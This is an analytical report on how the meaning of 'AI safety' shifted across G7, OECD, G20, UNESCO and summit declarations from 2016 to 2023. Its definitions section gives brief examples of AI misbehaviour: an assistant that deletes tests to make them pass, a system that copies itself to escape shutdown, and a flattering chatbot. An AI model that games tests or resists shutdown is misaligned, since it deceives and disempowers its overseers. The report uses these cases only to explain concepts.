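# How the meaning of "AI safety" has changed in intergovernmental declarations since 2017

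## What are these declarations, and how can we tell what "AI safety" means in them?

Intergovernmental declarations on artificial intelligence are texts in which a group of governments jointly state what they hope for from AI, what worries them about it, and what should be done. Their titles vary (communiqué, statement, recommendation, resolution, call), but this report calls them all declarations. A government that puts its name to one endorses it but, with few exceptions, has no legal duty to follow it.

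Many of these texts promise "safe" AI or work on "AI safety", but the meaning of those terms has changed. Sometimes safety means roughly what it means for a household appliance, which should not start a fire. Elsewhere, as in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, it also covers the risk of catastrophic harm from systems that people may fail to control. To work out which meaning applies, a reader has to know who wrote the text and under what rules, and read it closely.

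### Who writes them

Seven bodies matter most. They differ in how easily one unhappy government can stop a text.

| Body | Who belongs | Who writes the first draft | Can one member block a text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU also takes part | The country that holds the year's presidency | Yes in practice, since members work by consensus |
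| G20 | 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union | The country that holds the year's presidency | Yes by custom, though the others can go ahead without an objector |
| OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) | About forty mostly rich democracies; other countries may join individual recommendations | Staff and expert committees | Yes, by voting no; a member that abstains only exempts itself |
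| UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) | More than 190 states | Experts whom the agency's head appoints, then government negotiators | No; a majority can adopt a recommendation |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | A member state, called the sponsor | No, but any member can force a vote |
| UN Security Council | Five permanent members and ten elected ones | Usually one member, the "penholder" | Any permanent member can veto a resolution; any of the fifteen can stop a presidential statement |
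| AI summits, since Bletchley Park in 2023 | Whoever the host invites | The host | No; a government can only withhold its name |

The G7 and G20 have no founding treaty and no permanent staff. The host sets the agenda and circulates a draft, which officials known as sherpas negotiate until nobody objects. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, calls the G7 an incubator for AI policy. For example, in 2016 Japan proposed eight AI principles to its G7 partners that closely resemble those the OECD, and then the G20, later adopted. Consensus gives each member only a weak veto. When the United States stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the rest adopted a leaders' declaration anyway.

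The General Assembly has written rules, which the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs explains in a handbook for newcomers. The Assembly is presumed to adopt every draft without a vote unless someone requests one. A simple majority of those voting yes or no then decides, except on a few "important questions" such as peace and security, which require two thirds. A country that cannot stop a text can still distance itself from parts of it. In the United Nations transcript of one committee debate, Argentina "disassociates itself" from every paragraph at odds with its foreign policy and promises the chair a list.

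The UN General Assembly can approve a text by majority vote, whereas two objections would probably be enough to block a G7 communiqué. In late November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance that excludes military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The vote was 79 to 57, with the United States and the European Union objecting, according to EconoTimes in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EconoTimes counts 47 abstentions, while Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), counts 42 and says the full Assembly will take up the text in December.

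Security Council resolutions can bind states, unlike everything else in the table. The Council's presidential statements are not binding, but its members argue over them too. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members prepared a statement on terrorism for the anniversary of the 9/11 attacks in September 2026, the first in five years, and the talks over its new technology wording were reportedly tense.

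The AI summits are the most loosely organized of these forums. They have no charter or fixed membership, and each host starts largely from scratch. Their declarations are separate from the scientific report that the governments at Bletchley commissioned, though the two are easily confused. For the latest edition, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. Its definitions are therefore the experts' own, and governments did not endorse them by nominating advisers.

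These rules affect what a reader can infer from a declaration. A consensus text contains what the least willing member would accept. A majority text contains what one coalition wanted, and a summit text contains what the host wanted and could get others to endorse.

### Why governments fight over words that bind nobody

According to the Swiss handbook, General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding on member states, except on budget matters. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) complain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that much of the international work on AI rests on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. This raises the question of why a delegation would spend a night negotiating a single adjective.

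The wording of resolutions matters partly because they give orders to the UN's own staff, set up panels, commission reports and put items on next year's agenda. It matters mainly because later texts reuse it. Diplomats call wording from an earlier adopted text "agreed language", and they usually fall back on it when they cannot agree on anything new, since a government cannot easily object to a phrase it accepted the year before. A phrase adopted once may therefore last for a decade without its supporters having to argue for it again, even if other delegations regret letting it through.

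The working methods also favor keeping existing wording. Most Assembly resolutions come back every year or every few years, and United Nations editors advise delegates revising one to download the adopted version and build on it. During talks, the chair puts square brackets around disputed words and moves on. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for beginners, describes a strong convention against reopening any passage outside the brackets. At the end, the draft may go into a "silence procedure", in which the text stands unless a government objects by a deadline.

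The Swiss handbook gives more weight to agreed language that the Assembly adopted by consensus than to agreed language that it put to a vote. C-Fam's *The Importance of Consensus at the UN* is stricter and counts only the Assembly's consensus texts. C-Fam is an advocacy group with its own disputes over UN wording, so its rule partly serves its side in them, but both sources favor consensus. Consensus is still the norm in the Assembly, which adopted 72% of its resolutions without a vote in its latest session, according to WFUNA's *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2026). It is less common in the economic committee, where nine of the twelve drafts approved on 24 November 2026 went to a vote, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports.

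A phrase can also stay in use after the politics behind it change. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution that called for protecting human rights "throughout the life cycle of artificial intelligence systems", as quoted in eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Russian draft that the United States opposed in 2026 contains much the same wording.

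Deletions are therefore more informative than repetitions. When negotiators start from the old text, they may keep a phrase from habit, but they delete one only if someone wants it gone. This inference is weaker for the AI summits, because a new host who drafts from scratch can omit a phrase without anyone having decided to remove it.

Vagueness can also be deliberate, and the word "safe" is well suited to it. The UN's editors acknowledge "constructive ambiguity", wording that delegates leave unclear so that governments with different views can all accept it.

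### What "safety" can mean

Four senses of the word compete in the declarations.

Product safety is the old engineering sense of "safety", in which a system works as intended and does not injure people or damage property. A delivery robot that brakes before it reaches a child is safe in this sense. The UN still uses the word this way. In November 2025, a UN committee approved a draft called "Consumer product safety" by 171 votes to 2, according to the United Nations voting record.

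Security means protection against deliberate attack or hostile use, including threats to the state. A laboratory that keeps foreign spies from copying its model is working on security.

Some texts treat safety as the protection of rights. On this view, a welfare office makes its AI safer when it scraps a fraud detector that singles out immigrants. The UN General Assembly leaned toward this view in 2024 when it urged everyone to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, according to eTrade for all.

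The newest meaning of "AI safety" in the declarations is preventing catastrophic harm, defined as mass casualties or the breakdown of essential systems. An AI system is unsafe in this sense if it helps someone release an engineered virus that kills millions. Existential harm is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its own future.

A further group of terms describes how harm comes about, and from what:

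- Misuse is harm that people do by using AI for bad ends. A fraudster clones a daughter's voice and asks her parents for money.
- Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. A programming assistant, told to make the software pass its tests, deletes the tests.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. Engineers order a shutdown, and the system has already copied itself to computers they cannot reach.
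- Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 and is nothing of the kind in 2026.

Misalignment and loss of control often go together, but they are separate ideas. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, but its maker can still switch it off. A bank could also lose control of a perfectly obedient system by relying on it until no employee knew how to do the work. Authors also classify these risks differently. Scholefield and colleagues put scenarios in which humans lose control under "malfunction", next to bias and unreliability, where a reader looking for product safety might overlook them.

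A single document can cover nearly all of this. The contents page of Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment and secure facilities for testing models in the same chapter, and has a later heading for checking that a system works as specified.

### Has the concept simply grown?

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the most systematic account of this sprawl. It takes the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed in 2016 that words for harm tend to expand. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Its meaning then expanded vertically, to milder acts such as unrepeated or unintended ones, and horizontally, to new settings such as offices and the internet.

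Fearnley and Habli measure creep from the definition of safety used in safety science, the discipline behind safe aircraft and power stations. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and what counts as acceptable depends on the industry and the use. The harms are mostly physical and direct, though severe psychological injury also counts.

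From that baseline, they find horizontal creep: safety now includes systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software or damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk from future systems. One of their examples is a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, which sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. They also find vertical creep, with less severe harms to health, such as anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot, now counting as safety problems. They think this leads risk assessors to look at more of what can go wrong, but also causes disputes over what the field is for. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who thought the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

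Fearnley and Habli use their baseline definition for comparison and do not claim that it is the correct one. They call it dominant, especially in industry, but acknowledge that safety science has others, and they decline to judge whether the expansion is progress. They chose it because many researchers treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, because industrial standards such as IEC 61508 build on it, and because it is clear. These are good reasons to use it as a baseline, but clarity does not determine what a term ought to mean, and diplomats are not bound by IEC 61508.

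*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce all harms from AI systems. It rejects both treating the field as a branch of safety engineering and reserving the term for catastrophes from future systems. If this is right, bias and privacy were always part of safety, and including them does not broaden the term. The definition may well be the best one for organising research, but it is close to useless for tracing the wording of declarations, because it does not distinguish a text about deepfakes from one about extinction.

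Even safety engineers are questioning their field's focus on physical harm. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure from governments and researchers who find that focus necessary but insufficient. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask whether safety engineers can realistically take on moral, social and economic harms.

The creep account is weakest on existential risk. The baseline already includes death, and extinction is death on a much larger scale. Haslam's vertical creep covers only expansion towards milder things, so it cannot describe a concept that expands towards worse ones. Fearnley and Habli instead classify existential risk as horizontal creep, because it also covers the loss of human agency. This reasoning fits permanent disempowerment better than an engineered plague, which any safety engineer would recognise as a harm to health.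 They also trace much of the existential strand to movements such as effective altruism and longtermism, which suggests that two communities may have come to use the same word separately. A theory of expansion also does little to explain a word whose meaning later narrows.

The baseline is still useful because readers can use it to describe how far a text's use of "AI safety" has moved from it, and in which direction, without deciding that the move was a mistake.

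### Five questions for any text

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, gave Semafor some sensible advice in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Governments seldom oblige, so the reader has to recover the specific worry. Five questions do most of the work:

1. What harm does the text name?
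2. How severe is it?
3. By what route does it arrive: accident, misuse or misalignment?
4. Which systems does it come from?
5. Who must act?

Suppose a declaration said, "We call on companies to test their most capable models before release, so that nobody can use them to build weapons of mass destruction." The harm is death and injury from such weapons, and the severity is catastrophic. The route is misuse, because people would use the models to build the weapons. The systems are frontier AI. Companies are asked to act, but "call on" does not require them to, and the governments promise nothing themselves.

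If the sentence instead ended "so that no model can resist being shut down", the systems and the actors would be the same, but the route would be misalignment and the harm would be loss of control. The severity would be unspecified, because the sentence would no longer mention a consequence. With no ending, the sentence would also leave the harm and the route unspecified. It would only call for models to be tested, which a government worried about faulty products and one worried about extinction could both endorse. Such omissions are evidence, and in a negotiated text they are often the result of the negotiation.

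A search for "safety" would miss that invented sentence, which doesn't contain the word, and would find the vote on consumer products. This is one reason to distrust word counts. Searching for "control" is just as unreliable. At the 2016 meeting of G7 technology ministers, as CAIDP recounts, Japan's minister proposed rules to make AI networks "controllable by human beings". Using a word count, we would date the fear of losing control to that meeting, but the minister may have had runaway systems in mind, or only an off switch.

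Word counts also don't show that diplomats give some words more weight than others. In the UN's drafting guide, "requests" is neutral, "calls upon" is stronger, "urges" stronger still, and "demands" so strong that drafters rarely use it. To "take note of" a report is only to acknowledge receiving it. Reusing agreed language also distorts the totals, since a phrase that appears ten times may have been decided on once and copied nine times.

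Translation makes it harder to tell what "AI safety" means. The UN General Assembly issues its resolutions in six languages, and the UN editing team warns that ambiguous wording in the original can lead to different interpretations in the others. English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese, Russian and Spanish normally use one word for both (*anquan*, *bezopasnost* and *seguridad*). A shift from "safety" to "security" that stands out in an English text may therefore be hard to see in the Chinese one.

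Tallies of speeches have the same defect. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations in the Assembly's general debate brought up AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). These figures show a sharp rise in attention, but not how many of the 128 were worried about jobs, how many about deepfakes and how many about losing control of AI.

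## What did "safe" mean in the first G7, OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts?

In their first joint texts on artificial intelligence, adopted between 2017 and 2021, governments usually used "safe" to mean product safety. UNESCO's members came closer to treating safety as a matter of rights. The fear that people might lose control of AI had come up at a G7 meeting in Japan in 2016, but only traces of it appear in the later texts.

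### Japan's proposal for controllable AI

In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's information and communication technology ministers in Takamatsu, their first meeting in 21 years. Japan wanted common rules for AI research. A newspaper report from two weeks earlier, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), gave some of the reasons. Some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, and more and more people wanted safeguards against AI programs "running out of control and harming humans". They also wanted safeguards against a more immediate worry, AI programs leaking personal information.

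At the meeting Japan distributed a one-page document, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight principles for developers of networked AI. The third is "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". Security and safety are separate principles. The ministry explained security as robustness and dependability, while safety meant that the system should not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties. Japan's officials evidently thought of control as a separate problem, since people might be unable to stop a machine even if it had never injured anyone.

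At the closing press conference of the 2016 G7 ICT ministers' meeting, Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, mentioned the prediction that AI will someday match human intelligence and said she wanted the G7 to develop principles with the OECD and other bodies (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016). The other ministers were friendly to the proposal. Britain's minister, Ed Vaizey, called the Japanese approach "very sensible" and offered to help refine the principles. But the joint declaration that the ministers adopted (G7, 2016) mentions AI only once, between 5G and robotics in a list of technologies whose development they wanted to encourage, and does not mention controllability. Japan obtained an agreement to keep discussing a non-binding framework.

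Japan then weakened the proposal. *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*, written by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications around March 2017 as a follow-up to Takamatsu, suggests that it "may be necessary to focus on the benefits" of networked AI. In July 2017 the ministry's expert group published draft guidelines with nine principles. *Towards AI Network Society*, by ministry official Tsuchiya (2018), summarizes the new controllability principle as saying that developers should "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems", whereas in 2016 they were to ensure it. Under the 2017 wording, a developer could comply by carefully considering an off switch and deciding not to include one.

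The commentary attached to the guidelines was more concrete. According to the law professor Souichirou Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, it advised developers to test systems before use and to consider human supervision and countermeasures, such as shutting a system down or disconnecting it from the network. So by 2017 at least, "controllable" included being able to shut a system down. The safety principle was about robots and covered harm to life, body or property "through actuators or other devices" (an actuator is a part that moves). For this principle, the commentary recommended reducing the kinetic energy of such parts and adding automatic brakes.

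Nobody had publicly attacked the principle, but softening it fit the guidelines' stated philosophy of remaining non-binding and sparing developers any "excessive burden". Kozuka suspects the guidelines were also meant to give companies a safe harbor, so that a developer who had followed them could show good faith if something went wrong. For that to work abroad, other governments had to recognize the guidelines too, which gave Japan a reason to make them easy to accept.

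### Torino, Montreal and Charlevoix

The G7's ministers for technology and industry met next in Torino, Italy, in September 2017. Their declaration is about the "Next Production Revolution", and most of it deals with small businesses, broadband and data flows. The G7 (2017) ministers gave AI one paragraph of its own and a short annex. The annex mentions Japan's guidelines in parentheses, as an example of an event where people had exchanged views. It also lists nine subjects that stakeholders had been discussing, beginning with economic growth, job creation and productivity and ending with safety.

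Torino's main contribution was the adjective "human-centric", which nearly every later text repeats in some form. The ministers endorsed "human-centric A.I." as a source of innovation and digital growth but never defined it. In the annex, they wrote that AI is not only a technical matter and that countries should advance it "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values". They seem to have meant the phrase to exclude a purely technical approach, in which engineers build whatever they can and society copes with the results. Japan's earlier draft guidelines were more specific, describing a "human-centered society" in which everyone benefits from AI and keeps their dignity and autonomy. Neither version is chiefly about machines that escape control. The term also excluded very little in practice, since the G7's leaders promised the following year, in a single phrase, to promote "human-centric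 AI and commercial adoption of AI".

The G7 innovation ministers, meeting in Montreal in March 2018, discussed safety as a way to win customers (G7, 2018). They wrote that trust and adoption are necessary for economic growth, and that governments can encourage both by promoting "safe and reliable AI applications in the marketplace". They favored letting industry lead on safety in design and on guidance about "human intervention in AI decision-making processes". They also wanted to prevent misuse that could cause harm, but did not specify what harm.

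The leaders adopted much of this at their summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, in June. The G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes twelve commitments, three of which mention safety. The first includes safety as a subject for industrial research, alongside data quality and data security. The second lists safety among several issues, including liability, bias and "potential misuse". In the sixth, the leaders commit to fostering initiatives for safety and transparency and to providing guidance on human intervention.

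The Charlevoix text gives little detail on the five questions from the previous section. It lists loss of privacy, discrimination, harmful stereotypes and outdated worker skills as harms, but doesn't indicate how severe any of them might be. Misuse is the only route to harm the leaders name, and the text covers AI in general, without singling out the most capable systems. Governments and industry share the work, much of which is voluntary. The leaders are far more specific about trade, objecting to forced technology transfer, unjustified data localization and demands for source code.

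"Human intervention" differs from Japan's controllability, though the two may look alike. A bank clerk who can reverse a loan refusal can intervene in a decision, even if nobody at the bank can correct or shut down the system that made it.

### The OECD principle, clause by clause

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and its wording has lasted better than anything from the G7 meetings. More than fifty experts did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's digital economy committee turned their work into a draft, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments.

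The fourth principle is headed "Robustness, security and safety". Its first clause carries most of the meaning, and it is worth taking slowly.

The OECD says AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". The lifecycle runs from design through testing and deployment to operation, so a developer's duty continues after release. The OECD explains "robust" as able to withstand adverse conditions, including digital attacks.

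The duty applies "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". Product lawyers think in the same way when they expect a toy maker to plan for children putting the toy in their mouths, regardless of the instructions. The clause treats misuse as something a careful manufacturer plans for, and it does not distinguish between a careless customer and a terrorist.

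In all those conditions, the goal is systems that "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk", so some risk is acceptable. On which risks are unreasonable, the OECD's explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, refers readers to existing law in areas such as consumer protection, which already identifies them. It leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI. It gives cars and home appliances as examples of products that poor digital security could make unsafe.

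Under the second clause, developers and operators should keep records of data, processes and decisions so that somebody can work out afterwards what a system did. Such records would help after a car crash, but would be of little use after a disaster that left nobody able to investigate. Under the third clause, they should manage risks at every stage, with these given as examples: privacy, digital security, safety and bias. Since safety is listed separately from privacy and bias, the word cannot also cover all the harms AI might do.

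The first clause is broad enough to cover a rogue superintelligence, since a system that pursued its own aims would not be functioning appropriately and the risk of human extinction is presumably unreasonable. This breadth allowed later governments to read more into the text. But the clause covers a faulty household appliance in the same way, and nothing in the surrounding text suggests that the drafters had superintelligence in mind.

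The definition of an AI system supports the same reading. In 2019 the OECD's members defined one as a machine-based system that works toward "human-defined objectives". This makes misalignment hard to describe, because the definition covers only objectives that people set.

### What became of controllability

The OECD text's closest equivalent to Japan's principle is under a different heading, "Human-centred values and fairness", where those who develop and operate AI are told to provide safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The same passage mentions dignity, autonomy, privacy and non-discrimination, so the safeguard mainly protects people whom a machine is making decisions about, whereas Japan's principle was for the people trying to run the machine.

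Trade unions had pressed for something similar. After the experts' first meeting, TUAC, the union body that advises the OECD, published *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which calls for "human-in-command requirements", including a right to an explanation. The paper may have helped to produce the phrase about human determination, although the OECD's account of the drafting does not identify who proposed it.

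There is also no sign that a foreign government struck controllability out. A simpler explanation is that Japan's own cabinet-level principles did not list it under that name by the time the OECD text was ready. The 2016 and 2017 proposals came from the communications ministry, but the Cabinet Office was responsible for the government's overall vision of a high-technology society. In April 2018 the Cabinet Office set up its own group on AI principles, and Kozuka reports that this group received the ministry's guidelines as discussion material. Ichikawa (2025) dates the resulting Social Principles of Human-Centric AI to March 2019, the month in which the OECD committee approved its draft. The seven principles include privacy and security, but none is called controllability.

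### From the OECD to the G20 and UNESCO

Less than three weeks after the OECD vote, G20 ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and adopted principles drawn from the OECD text. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* lists the same five headings as the OECD text, including "robustness, security and safety". China, Russia and India accepted the OECD's vocabulary even though they were not OECD members.

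The G20 (2019) "supports" the principles for companies and other users of AI but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments. The safety principle was among those it supported, so most of the world's large economies had now agreed to its wording.

In November 2021, UNESCO's members adopted a longer and quite different text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack, whereas other texts tend to use the two words without distinguishing them. Both principles protect the environment and ecosystems as well as people. Much of the rest concerns human rights, and the Recommendation rules out some uses of AI, such as social scoring and mass surveillance.

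The Recommendation also covers control, at more length than the OECD's. A human should make the final determination where a decision is irreversible or a matter of life and death. People may choose to cede control to AI in limited contexts, but that choice and the responsibility remain theirs. This is a stronger commitment than "human intervention", but it still assumes that people hand over control on purpose. The Recommendation does not address a system that keeps or takes control against their wishes. Its long-term concern is that AI might unsettle people's sense of their own agency and worth, which is a serious philosophical concern but not one an engineer could test for.

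### Why catastrophe was missing

The subject was already known when these governments wrote their texts. In January 2017, eight months before Torino, the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers and others at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Each had the support of at least 90% of the participants. One principle calls for planning and mitigation of AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Another, which addresses misalignment, is that developers of highly autonomous systems should make sure the systems' goals align with human values. A third calls for strict control of AI that can improve or copy itself.

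Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both signed the Asilomar principles, and California's legislature passed a resolution supporting them in 2018. Kozuka, writing that year about Japan's guidelines, called the Asilomar principles one of the most famous sets of norms for AI. The expert group that prepared the OECD text included at least one AI researcher, from the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, according to the OECD's published membership list. The Asilomar principles also include an ordinary safety principle, that AI should be safe and secure throughout its operational life. The OECD Recommendation contains a close counterpart to this principle but none to those about catastrophic risks.

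So the drafters probably knew of these concerns and left them out. There are several possible reasons.

Some government may have objected to mentioning runaway AI. The published record of these meetings contains no such objection, though it would not necessarily show one, since delegations object in private. The United States is the most obvious candidate because it was home to the largest AI companies, but an American veto would not explain the UNESCO text. The United States had left UNESCO by the end of 2018, and the other members then wrote a text that contains no more about runaway AI than the OECD's.

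A better explanation is that officials thought the danger was real but far away. The US National Science and Technology Council took this view in its October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which Japan's follow-up to Takamatsu mentions. The council expected general AI to be at least decades away and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It thought governments would prepare best by dealing with the milder risks that already existed, such as those to security, privacy and safety. The G7 and the OECD went on to do broadly that. This was reasonable at the time, because in 2017 ministers could not point to any system that was plausibly hard to shut down.

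The third reason is that each organization described AI in terms of the problems it already knew how to handle. The G7 texts of 2017 and 2018 came out of meetings about industry and innovation. The preamble to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation cites the organization's earlier standards on privacy, cryptography and consumer protection in online commerce, and the Recommendation reads like an addition to them. UNESCO, which works on education, science and culture, produced a text about ethics.

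The last two explanations are hard to separate because AI became more capable and different officials took over the drafting at about the same time, in 2023. Either change could explain why catastrophic harm entered the declarations. The OECD's revision provides a partial test, since the same committee, under a new name, revised the same text after the technology had changed.

### What the OECD changed in 2024

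The revision came in two steps. Members approved a new definition of an AI system in November 2023 and changed the principles themselves on 3 May 2024. These are the differences that bear on safety:

| Subject | 2019 wording | Wording since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A system's objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" (since November 2023) |
| Risks that systems should not pose | "unreasonable safety risk" | "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
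| Systems that misbehave | No specific provision | Mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, so that they can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned safely |
| The human role | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| False information | No specific provision | Safeguards for "information integrity", where technically feasible |
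| Examples of risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Harmful bias, human rights "including safety, security, and privacy", labor and intellectual property rights |

The third row contains the most important addition. Mechanisms should exist for when AI systems "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour", so that the systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". In 2019 the members had described safety by the conditions in which people use a system, and now they also described it by what the system does. "Undesired behaviour" fits misalignment well, since it covers a system that works without a fault but does something its makers didn't want, though it fits a chatbot that swears at customers equally well.

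The clause does not specify who is responsible for the mechanisms, and it applies only "as appropriate". It assumes that the mechanisms will work and does not address the possibility that a system might resist them. "Undue harm" could mean anything from a wrongly refused loan to a mass-casualty attack. The OECD's summary of the revision describes systems being overridden or decommissioned "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words, so an automatic cut-out would satisfy it.

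It is still the closest that the OECD text has come to what Japan proposed in Takamatsu eight years earlier, though there is no evidence that anyone deliberately revived the Japanese principle. In a report to ministers in April 2024, the OECD (2024) judged the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" and attributed the need for changes to new technology, above all generative AI. Its officials had sent member governments a questionnaire the previous December, with questions about the risks of advanced models taken from the G7's work on the subject. This supports the view that the earlier text left out control more because the risk seemed distant than because of who drafted it. It does not settle the matter, because other governments had by then written about loss of control elsewhere, and the OECD's members could draw on their wording.

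Almost no one noticed the change in the last row of the table. In 2019 the OECD's members listed safety with privacy and bias as a separate kind of risk, but since 2024 they have listed it as one of several human rights. Their 2024 revision moved "safety" closer to the Asilomar sense in one clause and closer to the UNESCO sense in another. Both changes are still in force. The OECD's 2026 copy records no later revision, and the committee's next report on the text is due by May 2029.

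## When did catastrophic harm and misalignment enter the texts?

Catastrophic harm and misalignment entered the declarations in the autumn of 2023. On 7 September, the G7's technology ministers focused mostly on disinformation, copyright and privacy. On 30 October, the G7 published a code of conduct for companies that covers nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a text containing the words "catastrophic" and "alignment". The noun "misalignment" followed in Seoul in May 2024.

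### Hiroshima before the change

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By early 2023 the chatbot had 100 million monthly users, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The leaders discussed AI at a working lunch of about eighty minutes that also covered the world economy and trade.

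The G7 leaders' communiqué of 20 May treats AI as one of several new digital technologies, alongside "immersive technologies such as the metaverses". The leaders paid special attention to generative AI, which produces text and images, and told their ministers to set up a working group on it, the Hiroshima AI Process. They suggested that the group discuss governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use. "Safety" appears in a list of democratic values, just before protection from online harassment. In the next sentences, the leaders say they want technology companies to put safety and security first, and they mention the sexual exploitation of children on online platforms. They seem to have meant the safety of internet users, and nothing in the passage suggests they were worried about weapons or losing control of AI.

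Their officials had very probably heard of fears that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

Little had changed by the end of the summer. In a statement on 7 September, the G7 (2023) technology ministers relied on a stocktaking report that the OECD had written in July and August. The report's main concerns were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and fairness, followed by security and safety. The ministers promised a code of conduct and sketched ten principles for it, the first being that developers should take "appropriate safety measures" before release. The sketch does not mention weapons or self-copying models. The G7 therefore added both subjects in the fifty-three days between the statement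 and the finished code.

### The code of conduct and its American model

On 30 October 2023 the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed two voluntary documents, a set of eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that expands on them. Both concern "advanced AI systems", which include the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses). The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* calls on developers to identify and reduce risks but does not name the gravest ones. Of the two, only the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* names them, in a list of seven kinds of risk under its first action.

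Most of that list came from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains promises that several AI companies made in July. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses, and to look for particular dangers when doing so. The White House announced at the same time that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. Three months later, the G7's code listed the same dangers in the same order and repeated whole clauses, including the reminder that a model's hacking abilities may also be useful for defense. It also copied the companies' promise to consider weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", but left out the comma after "design".

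| Danger | US company commitments, July 2023 | What the G7 added in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Nuclear weapons, and a mention of "non-state actors" |
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws | The adjective "offensive" |
| Physical effects | Systems that use tools and control physical equipment | Interference with critical infrastructure |
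| Copying | Models that "self-replicate" | Models that train other models |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Breaches of privacy law, disinformation, and threats to democratic values and human rights |
| Spread | Nothing | An event that sets off a chain reaction |

The G7's list of dangers was longer than the American companies' list but came with a weaker duty. The companies had promised to give these dangers "significant attention", while the G7 wanted organizations to "devote attention" to them "as appropriate".

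The line on weapons describes misuse, since it concerns people using AI systems to build weapons more easily. The line on copying is harder to classify because the drafters did not explain what is wrong with a model that copies itself. They may have feared that its makers could not shut it down once it had spread to other people's computers, which would involve loss of control and probably misalignment. But the same words would cover a criminal who instructs a model to spread like a computer worm, which is misuse.

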